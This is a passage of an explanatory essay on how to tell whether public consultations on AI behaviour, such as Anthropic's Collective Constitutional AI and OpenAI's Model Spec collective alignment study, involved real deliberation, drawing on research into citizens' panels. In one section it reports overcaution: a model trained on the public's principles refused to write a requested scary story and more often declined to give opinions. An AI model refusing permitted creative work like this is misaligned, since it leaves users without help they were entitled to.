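# How to tell whether public input on AI behaviour came from good deliberation

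## What would count as good deliberation about how an AI should behave?

Companies that build AI models write documents setting out how the models should behave, and several have asked members of the public what that behaviour should be. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind among the firms that have experimented with such consultations. In some, people rank chatbot answers alone at a screen, while in others they read briefing papers, talk in small groups and question experts. Anyone who wants to rely on the resulting opinions needs to know how much thought and information went into them. Scholars of politics and communication have worked on the same problem for over two decades, mostly by studying citizens' panels on topics such as taxes and ballot measures. They hope to find deliberation, meaning discussion in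 which people exchange and weigh reasons and information before they judge.

### Model specifications and the public's way in

A model specification is a document stating how an AI model should behave. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec. Anthropic calls its version a constitution and uses it in training. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Model Spec combines hard rules, which no user or developer can override, with defaults, which apply until somebody asks for something else. For example, a ban on helping with bombs is a hard rule, while a tone of voice is a default. The document also includes short sample exchanges that show how a rule applies in a difficult case. OpenAI changes the document often, and in October 2026 reorganised it around five values, including honesty and minimising harm. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator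 Zvi Mowshowitz still reads it as a body of rules for action, whereas Anthropic's constitution emphasises character and virtue.

AI models don't always follow their developers' specifications. OpenAI tries to describe behaviour in its specification up to about three months ahead of what its current models do. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models against their developers' own documents, gave Anthropic's claude-3-7-sonnet an average of 84% and OpenAI's gpt-4.1 an average of 79%, with lower marks for gpt-4.1 on avoiding political manipulation. Newer models have replaced both, but when members of the public win a change to a specification's wording, the company still has to train a model to follow it.

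Public input can reach a specification in more than one way. People can propose and vote on principles that a company then uses in training, as in Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). They can also rank sample answers, from which researchers infer the rules people would prefer, as in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). OpenAI's staff then adopted some of the inferred changes and deferred or set aside others. Ovadya and colleagues grade how much power the public holds, using rules on AI persuasion as an example. At the lowest level, the company writes the rules itself. At the next, a public process makes recommendations, which the company interprets as it likes. Above that, the process produces finished rules that take effect unless the company vetoes them through a procedure fixed in advance. At higher levels still, the rules bind the company.

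A company should care whether public input is carefully considered, partly because of the questions it is asking. OpenAI argues that a more intelligent model will not settle what "helpful and safe" means, because the phrase hides choices between values on which people differ. Someone who has seen only one side of a trade-off has not really made that choice. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in its own survey of roughly a thousand people. Participants judged each case in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, and the company called for methods that give people more context and more time to deliberate. Deliberation also matters more as the public gains power, because a company can ignore a careless recommendation but must build a binding rule into the model. Ovadya and colleagues therefore warn against moving to higher levels of public power while participants remain uninformed.

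Quick reactions are still what a company needs when it wants to know, for example, whether users find a chatbot's tone irritating. Careful thought matters when the answer depends on facts people may not have, or on consequences for someone other than the person answering.

### Collecting preferences, holding a discussion, deliberating well

Descriptions of these exercises often fail to distinguish between value elicitation, discussion and deliberation. Value elicitation is any procedure that collects people's views on how an AI should behave, such as an online survey. It can include discussion but doesn't have to. Discussion requires people to talk to one another, and deliberation requires them to use that discussion in a particular way.

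In *What counts as deliberation?*, the communication scholar John Gastil observes that people say a jury has gone off "to deliberate" when all they know is that it has left the courtroom. The jury may reach a hasty verdict without discussing anything. Knobloch and Gastil (2022), in *How Deliberative Experiences Shape Subjective Outcomes*, hold that deliberation begins when participants move beyond exchanging evidence and opinions and start forming an informed judgment that takes several options and perspectives into account. Politeness and agreement are both poor tests of whether this has happened. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) notes that a polite discussion can still fail to bring the participants' perspectives together, and that people can come to share a line of reasoning while still disagreeing about what to do.

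Much of the research concerns mini-publics, which are groups of ordinary people who study and discuss an issue. Organisers usually choose members by stratified random selection, a lottery that keeps the mix of ages, regions and so on close to the population's. In the Citizens' Initiative Review, the American example that Knobloch and Gastil examined, 20 to 24 people spend four or five days on a single ballot measure. They hear advocates from both sides and question experts, then write a statement for other voters. The format is designed for deliberation, but an evaluator still needs a standard to judge whether a given panel deliberated.

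Gastil defines good deliberation in two parts. The analytic part asks whether the group built a solid base of information, worked out which values were most at stake, identified a broad range of solutions, weighed their pros, cons and trade-offs, and made the best decision it could. Knobloch and Gastil accept personal experience and stories as evidence, as well as statistics, provided they bear on the decision, and they expect participants to look for unintended consequences. Whether the group made the best possible decision is hard to measure, because there is no known correct answer to how a chatbot should behave, so an evaluator will mostly be judging the steps that lead up to the decision.

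The social part covers whether the group gave its members adequate chances to speak, made sure they understood one another, considered other people's ideas and experiences, and treated one another with respect. Adequate chances need not be equal, because, as Knobloch and Gastil observe, some participants may need more time than others for a minority's experience to be heard at all. To assess comprehension, *Online Deliberation Design* (2013) suggests asking participants either to say how well they understood others or to demonstrate it. Demonstration is better evidence, since people who have misunderstood an argument rarely know it.

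A group can do well on one part of Gastil's standard and badly on the other. Six courteous people who share a false belief about how chatbots work will do well on respect but badly on information. A well-informed group may still let two confident members settle everything. The standard requires both parts, and a group can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

### An example: political messages for one voter

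In its Model Spec of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) said that a chatbot may not write a political message tailored to one particular voter. The assistant could write a persuasive speech for a broad audience, but it could not help to manipulate the views of a specific person or demographic group. In one example, a user asks for a letter that plays on the insecurities of a neighbour, John, to turn him against the mayor. The assistant declines and offers to draft a persuasive letter that does not target John personally.

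LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports substantial support among OpenAI's survey participants for more tailored political content, but the company kept its restriction because of the risk of individual targeting on a large scale. OpenAI overrode the participants' preference partly on the ground that the survey had captured individual preferences about particular prompts, and that participants had not necessarily considered wider effects such as targeted persuasion.

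A quick answer might be "no, that's manipulation" or "yes, canvassers have always done it". Either could be correct, but both lack most of the analytic half of Gastil's list, beginning with the facts.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran experiments with 76,977 UK adults in which chatbots argued for a set position on a political issue. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to made it only 0.43 percentage points more persuasive on average, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Someone who came to a deliberation worried about personalisation might leave more worried about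 false statements, which a rule against personalisation would not prevent.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks, while one openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The result suggests that persuasion by chatbot depends heavily on whether people end up in a persuasive conversation. Velez and colleagues also cite earlier work in which opinion on an immigration policy shifted clearly only under microtargeting (fitting the message to the recipient), so a small average effect may hide large effects of tailoring on some issues.

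An informed participant would also notice that neither experiment quite matches John's case. Both tested conversations between a chatbot and the person it was trying to persuade, whereas John would get a letter from someone who knows him. Hackenburg and colleagues personalised the conversations using people's stated attitudes, their reasons and some demographic details, which differ from a neighbour's knowledge of John's private insecurities. Tailoring seems to add little on average in the settings researchers have tried, and the evidence on exploiting personal weaknesses is limited.

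Such facts do not settle the question, because several values are involved. People have an interest in speaking freely about politics and getting help to do it well. John has an interest in making up his own mind. A candidate without money has an interest in using tools that richer campaigns already buy from consultants. There are also more options than yes and no. A rule could allow messages that address a voter's known interests (bus routes, farm subsidies) and exclude those that appeal to fears. It could permit single letters and forbid bulk production, or require the message to disclose that an AI wrote it.

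Participants then have to weigh options that all have drawbacks. OpenAI included the case of a 41-year-old father who is leaning towards one candidate and asks the assistant to change his mind. Refusing seems harsh when he wants his own beliefs tested. But the assistant cannot check who is typing, and if it complied, anyone could get a tailored message by pretending to be its target. OpenAI's compromise was for the assistant to give him relevant information and general arguments for the other candidate, without tailored persuasion. A participant who accepts that compromise should be able to say what the father loses by it, and one who rejects it should be able to address the risk of impersonation.

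After all this, one person might favour letters that appeal to a voter's interests, refuse any that exploit private weaknesses, and accept that some liars will get through. Another might want a complete ban because they think no model can reliably tell the two kinds of letter apart. Both have deliberated well by the analytic standard, even though they disagree. The social standard applies to how they reached their views, such as whether the volunteer for the penniless candidate had a proper chance to speak, and whether the person who wanted a ban could state the volunteer's case in terms the volunteer would accept.

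### What a measure has to get right

Nobody can watch another person weigh reasons. Evaluators work from outward signs, and there are three things to ask about any score they produce.

Reliability is how consistently repeated measurements, or different coders, give the same score. If two trained readers give the same transcript three and eight out of ten, the scores reflect the readers more than the discussion. Construct validity is how well a measure captures the concept it is named after. A questionnaire titled "quality of deliberation" might mostly measure whether people enjoyed the day, even if it is perfectly reliable. Criterion validity is how well a measure's scores agree with, or predict, an independent sign of the same thing.

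Any independent sign of good deliberation needs its own justification. Knobloch and Gastil mention a 2008 comparison by Gastil and others in which participants' own ratings of deliberative quality were associated with convergence in their policy attitudes, while experts' coding of quality was not. This result supports asking participants only if convergence is a sign of good deliberation, and groups also converge when the quieter members give in.

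Four kinds of evidence are available. Organisers can ask participants afterwards what they thought of the process. They can also test what participants know and compare their opinions before and after. Researchers can score what people said in the discussion, for example with the Discourse Quality Index, which rates speeches on justification, respect and related features. Researchers can also examine how the group's opinions fit together, for example with the Deliberative Reason Index. For each pair of participants, this index compares how closely they agree on the beliefs and values relevant to a choice with how closely they agree in ranking the options.

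None of these measures covers all of Gastil's standard. Participants are well placed to report whether others treated them with respect, but not whether the group overlooked an important fact. As Knobloch and Gastil point out, they may lack the information they would need to notice. A knowledge test is better at detecting such gaps, but it is a poor measure of whether participants respected each other.

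### Who took part is a separate question

Ovadya and colleagues ask separately whether a process is representative of the relevant population, whether its participants are informed, and whether they reason deliberatively. These questions are separate because people in a representative national sample may answer every question in four seconds, while a dozen friends who reason well about chatbots represent only themselves.

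In practice, spending more on one of these qualities leaves less for the others. OpenAI reached about a thousand people living in 19 countries, each of whom reviewed between five and twenty prompts. In a Citizens' Initiative Review, two dozen people work for days. A panel that small gives a poor estimate of what a population thinks, however well its members reason. Even if they were chosen purely at random, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question would be about 20 percentage points either way, compared with about three for a random sample of a thousand. OpenAI's participants were not a random sample of the world, so the three-point margin does not apply to them.

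The two questions overlap in one respect. Knobloch and Gastil distinguish external inclusion, which concerns who takes part, from internal inclusion, which concerns whether participants get a fair hearing. If no participant has ever been the target of a campaign built on fear, the group may never hear what that is like, and so has less information to work with. The transcript could still score highly for justification and respect, because coders can only score what people said.

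## What did Anthropic and OpenAI measure when they asked the public?

Anthropic and OpenAI each asked about a thousand people how a chatbot should behave, turned the answers into text for a model specification, and published detailed accounts of the process. Both measured agreement with some care, but neither tested what participants knew, let them argue with one another, or checked whether they would answer differently after more thought.

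### Anthropic: voting on statements

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, recruited 1,002 US adults for the experiment reported in *Collective Constitutional AI*. The sample resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it, because pilots without this filter had attracted more spam. The filter was the closest the experiment came to checking knowledge, but it measured only exposure, and someone can read many articles about ChatGPT and still believe that it looks up its answers in a database.

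Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. They can choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure", but they cannot reply to a statement. The researchers wrote the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by the constitution Anthropic already used for its Claude models. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before writing one, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person.

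Moderators cut the collection to 275 statements, so the average participant voted on at most about one in seven of them. The moderators removed duplicates, abuse, and requests that a change to the constitution could not fulfil. For example, they rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. The participant who wrote that may have had a serious concern but a mistaken idea of what the chatbot could do. In a mini-public, an expert could have corrected the mistake, and the participant could have proposed something workable.

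### How Polis groups voters and finds agreement

Polis puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It uses principal component analysis to find the two directions in which the rows differ most. It plots participants along these directions on a flat map, where people who voted alike sit close together, then uses k-means clustering to divide them into groups of nearby points. Anthropic's participants fell into two groups, based only on how they voted.

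The researchers then gave each statement a score called group-aware consensus (GAC). To calculate it, they estimated the probability that a random member of each group would agree with the statement, and multiplied the results. With two groups, the formula is:

GAC = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose group A contains 80% of the participants and group B the other 20%. If 95% of group A and 50% of group B agree with a statement, 86% of all participants support it, but its GAC is 0.48. A statement that 86% of each group supports has the same overall support and a GAC of 0.74. Multiplying the groups' agreement rates therefore stops a large group from outvoting a small one. The score also depends on how many groups the clustering produces, since three groups with 86% support each would give a GAC of 0.64.

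The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and kept the 95 highest-scoring public statements, because they expected their training method to work more reliably on a document of similar length. This put the cutoff score at 0.723, which a statement could reach with about 85% support in each group. The researchers acknowledge that they had no true reference point for this threshold. After merging similar statements and rewording them as instructions ("Choose the response that..."), they had a constitution of 75 principles.

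### The statements that dropped out

Some statements, such as proposals that an AI should have emotions or be an ordained minister, failed because few people liked them. Others failed because the two groups disagreed about them. One of these statements was that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another was that it should put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. Both were seed statements that the researchers included to cover a range of views. Their seed statements on free speech and on the needs of marginalised communities are also missing from the finished constitution.

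A method designed to find consensus should drop such statements, but deliberation is most useful for the kind of choice they contain. A group that talked it through might have worked out when individual liberty should give way, or found that its members disagreed less over actual cases than over slogans. Polis recorded the split, and the model got no guidance on the issue.

The researchers also calculated a polarisation index for each statement, defined as one minus the gap between the shares of "agree" and "disagree" votes. An even split scores 1 and unanimity scores 0. The median was 0.25, the score a statement would get if, for example, 85% agreed and 10% disagreed. *Collective Constitutional AI* takes this as a sign that public participation in AI development could transcend partisan divides.

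That conclusion seems too hopeful. The successful principles include choosing the response that is "most respectful", "as smart as possible" and "has the most good qualities", and few people would vote against any of these. The researchers note that people may accept a principle but disagree about how to apply it, and they left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve.

Another of the public's principles was to choose the "least scary" response. When the researchers requested a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public's principles declined to write one, while a model trained on Anthropic's own constitution began a story about a girl alone in a house at night. People who voted for a chatbot that isn't scary may have been thinking of threats rather than a user who wants a horror story. The researchers suggest showing future participants examples of model behaviour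 so they can see how an abstract principle would affect the model's responses.

### Testing the model that came out

Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, uses written principles to choose between pairs of a model's responses, and these choices guide further training. The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one, keeping everything else the same, so any difference between the models could only come from the principles. The two sets of principles overlapped by roughly half. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

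The two models scored almost identically on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. On a test of social stereotypes, the public model was less biased in all nine categories, including age, race and disability. In a comparison with US opinion surveys, the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less representative of every political group than the standard model's, probably because the public model more often declined to give an opinion. Human raters found the two models about equally helpful and rated the standard model slightly better on harmlessness, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

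These results show that a company can train a model on public principles without making it less capable. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely the model follows those principles, and the results don't show how well participants had thought about them. People could vote for "treat everyone equally" without much thought and still produce a less biased model, and a well-considered rule that allowed more blunt speech might raise the bias score.

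### OpenAI: ranking four responses

OpenAI asked people to judge particular responses, which avoids some of the vagueness of general principles. In its collective alignment study of August 2025, each participant read a series of prompts, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI wrote the prompts to cover subjects on which reasonable people might differ. About a third of participants lived in the US, and all had to read English, although they could explain their rankings in their own language.

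Participants did not read the Model Spec. To compare their preferences with it, OpenAI built a Model Spec Ranker, a language model that was given the Spec and ranked the same four responses by its rules. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was concentrated around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

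The 80% figure measures how well people's preferences match one model's reading of the Spec. Different readers could apply the same rule in different ways, and OpenAI gives the example of the rule that the assistant should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. The model had also been trained earlier on data about human preferences, so its rankings may have matched participants' partly because of that training rather than the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges both problems. Its researchers could ask colleagues what a rule was meant to say during internal review, but they couldn't do this for the hundreds of thousands of rankings the study needed.

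### From rankings to changes in the Spec

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In the automated version, a language model looked for patterns in where the ranker's rankings differed from participants' and suggested new wording. It then ran the ranker with the new wording and kept the suggestions that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other version, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a language model judged whether participants' written explanations supported, contradicted or did not address each one. The researcher noticed some things the automated version missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want the assistant to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent.

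OpenAI sorted the proposals into clarifications, which stated more plainly what its existing principles already implied, and changes of principle, which departed from them. It was less willing to change rules near the top of its hierarchy, which users and developers cannot override. It set some proposals aside on grounds of principle or feasibility, and it kept its restriction on tailored political messages. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant.

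OpenAI's staff weighed considerations that the participants had not been asked about, including whether a permissive rule could allow large-scale manipulation and whether a model could reliably work out a user's intentions. OpenAI calls this internal review "deliberation", and it was the only stage in which people discussed the trade-offs together.

OpenAI says participants judged behaviours in isolation, "without weighing tradeoffs between principles". It gives the example of erotica, which participants assessed without considering children's safety or the risk that users might become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. A person can prefer an explicit reply to a polite refusal when shown both, and still oppose a rule that would produce explicit replies for everyone.

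### CoVal: asking for the criteria behind a choice

A ranking shows which response someone prefers but not why. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) provides further data from the same participants that helps explain their rankings. After ranking the responses to a prompt, participants rated six criteria that a response might meet, such as citing evidence or avoiding moral judgment, from -10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also add their own criteria. After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

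The criteria show disagreements that the rankings alone might not. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny (one man having several wives) in rural Senegal. One criterion was that the response should avoid moral or religious commentary unless asked, and another was that it should include Islamic context to explain the practice. Both received positive ratings, although they conflict.

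The participants had no way to resolve it, because they never saw the criteria that others had written. Each written-in criterion has only its author's rating. If one participant thought of a consequence that everyone else had overlooked, the others had no chance to change their minds.

The scoring method also gives such an idea less weight. In the full version of the dataset, Hitzig and colleagues multiply a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion with sixteen raters counts twice as much as one with the same average rating from a single rater. Here the other people had no opportunity to express an opinion, although it is sensible to be cautious about an opinion that only one person has expressed.

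Hitzig and colleagues also produced a shorter version with up to four criteria per prompt. A language model merged similar criteria and helped select highly rated ones that did not conflict, and people reviewed its work. For the prompt about polygyny, the shorter list left out both the request for Islamic context and the request to avoid religious commentary. In a deliberation, the participants would have had to discuss that conflict themselves. The researchers warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among the people surveyed.

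To test the criteria, the researchers asked 982 people to rank responses, some of them newly written, to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the response with the higher CoVal score in a little over 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The scores predicted the group's combined ranking better, putting about three-quarters of pairs in the right order. They also predicted the preferences of 297 new participants who had not helped to write the criteria.

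This is evidence of criterion validity, because the scores predict an independent set of preferences. It supports using CoVal to learn what people like in a response and some of their reasons. But people's unconsidered preferences can be just as predictable as their considered ones. The other 685 people in the test had taken part in the original study and returned to prompts they had seen before. The researchers used this second round to test the criteria, but with a different design they could have checked whether these participants' judgments had changed.

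### What the three exercises left unmeasured

Each exercise collected something related to knowledge or reasoning, but not enough to show that participants had deliberated.

| Exercise | What the researchers measured | Participants' knowledge | Exchange of reasons | Change after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting on Polis | Agreement within and across opinion groups; the trained model's ability, bias and ratings from users | Screening for exposure to AI news and conversation, with no test | Votes on other people's statements, with no replies | No comparison of earlier and later views |
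| Ranking responses | Match between people's rankings and the Model Spec Ranker's | No test | Written explanations for the researchers | No comparison of earlier and later views |
| Rating criteria | Importance of each criterion; how well the criteria predicted later rankings | No test | Written-in criteria that other participants never saw | A second round, used to test the criteria |

Researchers could still learn more from some of the data. Anthropic's team did not analyse which statements attracted many "pass / unsure" votes, but suggested this for future work. Many such votes might mean that people needed more information on the subject, although a pass can also mean indifference. Researchers could also check whether the explanations written by OpenAI's participants mentioned effects on anyone besides the user, but not how participants would have responded to an objection, since nobody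 raised one. Meta's Community Forum, by contrast, surveyed its participants before and after they discussed the issues.

### Is a survey of raw preferences good enough?

These consultations arguably did not need to be deliberative. Social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, has long treated preferences as worth counting in their own right. A survey can count far more of them than a panel can, and no confident speaker can dominate it. *Collective Constitutional AI* also appeals to the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that people who disagree about principles may still accept the result of a fair procedure. On Polis, everyone could propose statements and have their votes counted.

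Deliberation also has a drawback for a company that wants to know how its users will react. After a four-day panel on chatbot behaviour, participants may know much more than the people they were meant to represent, and may react differently to the same chatbot response.

This defence works as long as the company describes the results as preferences. OpenAI mostly does. It calls its study an early-stage experiment, says the study was designed to reveal individual preferences on specific prompts, and calls for more deliberation before it makes more consequential changes. *Collective Constitutional AI* is less consistent. It describes Polis as a platform for "online deliberation", but later says future work could have participants deliberate with each other instead of submitting individual statements and votes. The 2023 process was value elicitation by the definition used here.

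OpenAI had good reason to worry that participants who wanted more tailored political messages had not thought about persuasion on a large scale. But the participants who agreed with the Spec had not weighed the trade-offs either. If a lack of reflection is a reason to discount disagreement with the company, it is also a reason to discount some of the 80% agreement. Otherwise the company can accept the public's unconsidered views only when they support its existing rules.

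### Public input in the 2026 documents

In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had made many changes to its Model Spec since the first version in response to feedback forms, published criticism and "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs". It also said it was investing in collective alignment as a way for the public to give feedback. OpenAI described the changes only in general terms, and its staff still approve the final text.

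It is less clear whether public input contributed to the October 2026 revision. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it made the update because models are taking more consequential actions and need good judgment where their instructions run out. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists among the additions a section on using context, such as earlier conversations, and new defaults on human agency and social norms. Neither the reason nor these additions point to a particular consultation. Wording that OpenAI adopted after the 2025 study may survive in the new version, but it would be hard to trace, because Mowshowitz found many passages moved or reworded when he compared the two versions.

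In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, the public's votes shaped a model that researchers trained to compare with one based on the constitution Anthropic was then using for Claude. It remains unclear whether the votes had any effect on the company's 2026 constitution.

OpenAI's new structure would also make it easy to run an uninformative consultation. Mowshowitz says that few people would disagree with any of the Spec's five values, and that the values often conflict. If OpenAI asked the public to vote on each value separately, it would probably find overwhelming agreement, but it would still not know what people want a chatbot to do when respecting a user's choice means letting that user come to harm.

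## What does it show when participants say the process was good?

Anthropic and OpenAI collected votes and rankings without any discussion, so their participants had none to rate. Organisers who hold discussions usually give participants a questionnaire at the end, and the ratings tend to be high, as they were for Meta's Community Forum. A company might offer such ratings as proof that the public deliberated well. How much the ratings prove depends on what the organisers asked, because participants know a lot about some parts of a discussion and very little about others.

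### Satisfaction, respect and learning

The broadest questions are about satisfaction. Knobloch and Gastil asked members of the Citizens' Initiative Review to rate their "overall satisfaction with the CIR process" on a five-point scale. A high average suggests that people don't regret coming and might come again, which is useful to an organiser planning a second panel. But it doesn't show why they were satisfied. One person may have liked the experts, another the company, and another that the panel ended up agreeing with her.

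Questions about fairness and respect are narrower. Knobloch and Gastil asked how often "other participants treated you with respect today" and whether people had sufficient opportunity to express their views. Participants are the best witnesses on these points, because an observer can't easily tell whether a silent panellist is listening happily or has given up after two interruptions.

In *Using Quali-Quantitative Indicators for Assessing the Quality of Citizen Participation*, Mannarini and Fedi (2018) also asked members of three Italian citizens' juries about things that might have gone wrong. Jurors rated how far they agreed with statements such as "Some jurors dominated the discussion", and one about disagreeing with the rest of the jury that included the words "I often did not stand up to defend my views". People have little reason to admit this if it isn't true, so bad ratings for fairness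 are stronger evidence than good ones.

Questions about learning and reasoning come closest to what a company wants to know, but they are also the ones participants are least able to answer. Knobloch and Gastil asked whether panellists had "learned enough this week to make an informed decision" and how well the review had done at "weighing the most important arguments and evidence" on each side. A panellist who answers favourably is reporting confidence, which is useful to know because a panel whose members feel unready to decide probably is unready. But people can feel just as well informed after reading a one-sided briefing as after reading a balanced one.

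### Fifteen Citizens' Initiative Reviews

Knobloch and Gastil surveyed 318 people at fifteen reviews between 2010 and 2018, with a response rate above 98%. The reviews covered different topics, including rent control, marijuana and the labelling of genetically modified food, but they all followed the same basic procedure, so the researchers could pool the answers.

Two scales, each running from 1 to 5, summarised the panellists' answers. The scale for analytic rigour combined four questions from the final survey about how well the review had weighed each side's arguments and considered the values behind them. The scale for democratic discussion combined four questions that panellists answered at the end of every day, about respect, the chance to speak, considering other views, and trouble following the discussion. Rigour averaged 4.21 and democratic discussion 4.41. Satisfaction averaged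 4.49 and the sense of having learned enough 4.65, and the most common answer to both of these questions was the highest available.

The researchers then tested whether people who rated the process more highly also reported better outcomes. The table gives the average difference in each outcome for each extra point on one scale, holding the other scale, party and gender constant.

| | Satisfaction | Learned enough | Opinion change |
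|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic rigour | 0.48 | 0.31 | −0.04 |
| Democratic discussion | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Variation explained by the whole model | 38% | 23% | 1% |

Panellists' ratings of the process are strongly linked to their satisfaction and learning, but neither link to opinion change is statistically significant. Opinion change is how far a panellist's position on the ballot measure moved, in either direction, from before the review to after it. It averaged 1.21 points on a five-point scale, so many people changed their position, but their ratings of the process did little to predict which people changed.

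Part of the trouble may be how the researchers had to measure it. The organisers didn't want to push people into taking sides early, so in every year except 2014 the researchers waited until the end to ask what panellists had thought at the beginning. People answering from memory were more likely to say they had been undecided, and the recorded changes were smaller than in 2014. Panellists seem to have misremembered their own opinions from a few days earlier, which is a reason to be careful with their reports of what they learned.

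The first four reviews lasted five days, but from 2014 the organisers cut them to three and a half, largely to save money. Panellists in the shorter reviews were less sure that they had learned enough (4.57 against 4.83) and changed their opinions less (1.12 against 1.42), yet their ratings of analytic rigour were not significantly lower. The lost time may not have harmed the analysis, or panellists may not have noticed the harm because none of them had seen the longer version. Knobloch and Gastil note that the longer reviews were also the earliest, so other changes over the years could explain the differences.

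People who rated the process as more rigorous also changed their opinions less in the short reviews, but more in the long ones. Knobloch and Gastil had not predicted this, and they suggest that people in a hurried process may learn quickly but resist changing their minds. There were only four long reviews, so this explanation is a guess worth testing on other panels.

### A general good feeling

Knobloch and Gastil conclude that their findings support the claim that deliberation itself makes the public more informed and engaged. But a halo effect could also explain much of the pattern. Someone who goes home in a good mood may give high marks to everything, including the balance of the arguments, the facilitators and her own learning.

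A halo can produce large correlations even when deliberation contributes nothing to them. Suppose that half the variation in each of two answers comes from a general good feeling and the other half is specific to each question. The answers will correlate at 0.5 even if the questions have nothing else in common. If the same is true of both process scales and of satisfaction, the two scales together will explain a third of the variation in satisfaction. Knobloch and Gastil's model explained 38%. The one-half share is only illustrative, but the example shows that a halo could be big enough to matter.

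The questions on rigour, satisfaction and learning were all on the final questionnaire, so panellists' mood on the last afternoon could have affected all of their answers. The answers on democratic discussion are less vulnerable to this because panellists gave them day by day, but some people give generous marks all week. Opinion change is the only outcome in the table that isn't a form of praise. A cheerful person has no particular reason to report a bigger change, so a halo effect would produce strong links to satisfaction and learning and a weak link to opinion change, which is what the researchers found. Good deliberation could produce the same pattern, because people may consider an issue carefully and keep their original view.

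Comparing individuals also makes it hard to learn about the process, because two people on the same panel hear the same witnesses and follow the same agenda. If one gives the review a five for rigour and the other a three, they may have had different experiences in small groups, but much of the difference probably comes from the people themselves. To learn whether better reviews have better results, researchers need to compare whole reviews, and Knobloch and Gastil acknowledge that fifteen reviews is a small sample for that.

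### Adding outside observers

Observers can give a second opinion that doesn't depend on how participants feel. Gastil compared participants' ratings with observers' for the Australian Citizens' Parliament of 2009, in which 150 randomly selected people met in Canberra to discuss how to strengthen the country's political system. He also examined the Online Parliament that preceded it. According to ParticipateDB's *Australia's 2009 Citizens' Online Parliament*, the online stage ran for three months and was meant to generate proposals for the Canberra meeting.

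Gastil based the survey questions on his two-part definition, so participants and observers judged the analysis and the social side of the discussion by the same criteria. The observers were undergraduates on his public deliberation course, thousands of miles from the event. He thought they had probably applied the definition conscientiously but with uneven precision, and he treated their view as a useful counterpoint to the participants' experience.

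Participants knew whether they had understood the last speaker or kept quiet about an objection, while the students knew what a rigorous analysis should include and had no stake in believing that the weekend had been worthwhile. If the students gave lower marks, the participants might have been too kind or the students too strict, and it would be impossible to tell which from the ratings alone. Agreement would be more reassuring, especially on respect, which participants know about directly. But when rating the analysis, both groups could still overlook the same missing fact.

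In *Did They Deliberate?*, Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues (2013) went further in evaluating the first two Oregon reviews. Three researchers watched each five-day panel and graded every part of the agenda, judging, for instance, whether a witness's information was relevant, accurate and sufficient. Panellists filled in questionnaires each day, and a research assistant checked every claim in the panels' published statements against the transcripts and written evidence. The researchers concluded that the reviews met a reasonable standard of deliberation, and identified features that had helped and hindered it.

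Each method in the Oregon evaluation made up for some weaknesses of the others. Fact-checking can test statements that panellists can't check from memory, but it doesn't show who felt ignored. The observers' grades were not independent of one another, however, because the observers discussed them after each session. The fact-check could show whether the evidence that reached the panel supported a claim, but not whether the panel had missed something important that nobody mentioned.

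### When ratings predict a change in attitudes

The best evidence for trusting participants' ratings comes from *Ideology, attitude change, and deliberation in small face-to-face groups* (Gastil, Black and Moscovitz, 2008), which compared groups and measured attitudes separately from the ratings. The study brought together 57 groups of people who had not worked together before. Each group discussed three public problems for 30 to 60 minutes, and members completed questionnaires before and afterwards. Knobloch and Gastil cite this study for the link between participants' ratings and converging attitudes, a link that experts' coding did not show.

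If that is right, participants noticed something about their discussions that the experts missed. A halo effect can't easily explain the link, because the researchers calculated attitude change from answers given before and after the discussion, rather than asking participants whether the group had converged.

But Gastil and colleagues' own summary describes the result differently. They report that groups with higher self-rated deliberation had more *variance in attitude change*, meaning that their members changed by more unequal amounts. This can happen when a group converges. If one member starts at 2 on a seven-point scale and another at 6, and both end at 4, their changes are +2 and −2. It can also happen when a group splits. Two members who both start at 4 and end at 2 and 6 have changes of −2 and +2, which have exactly the same variance. In general:

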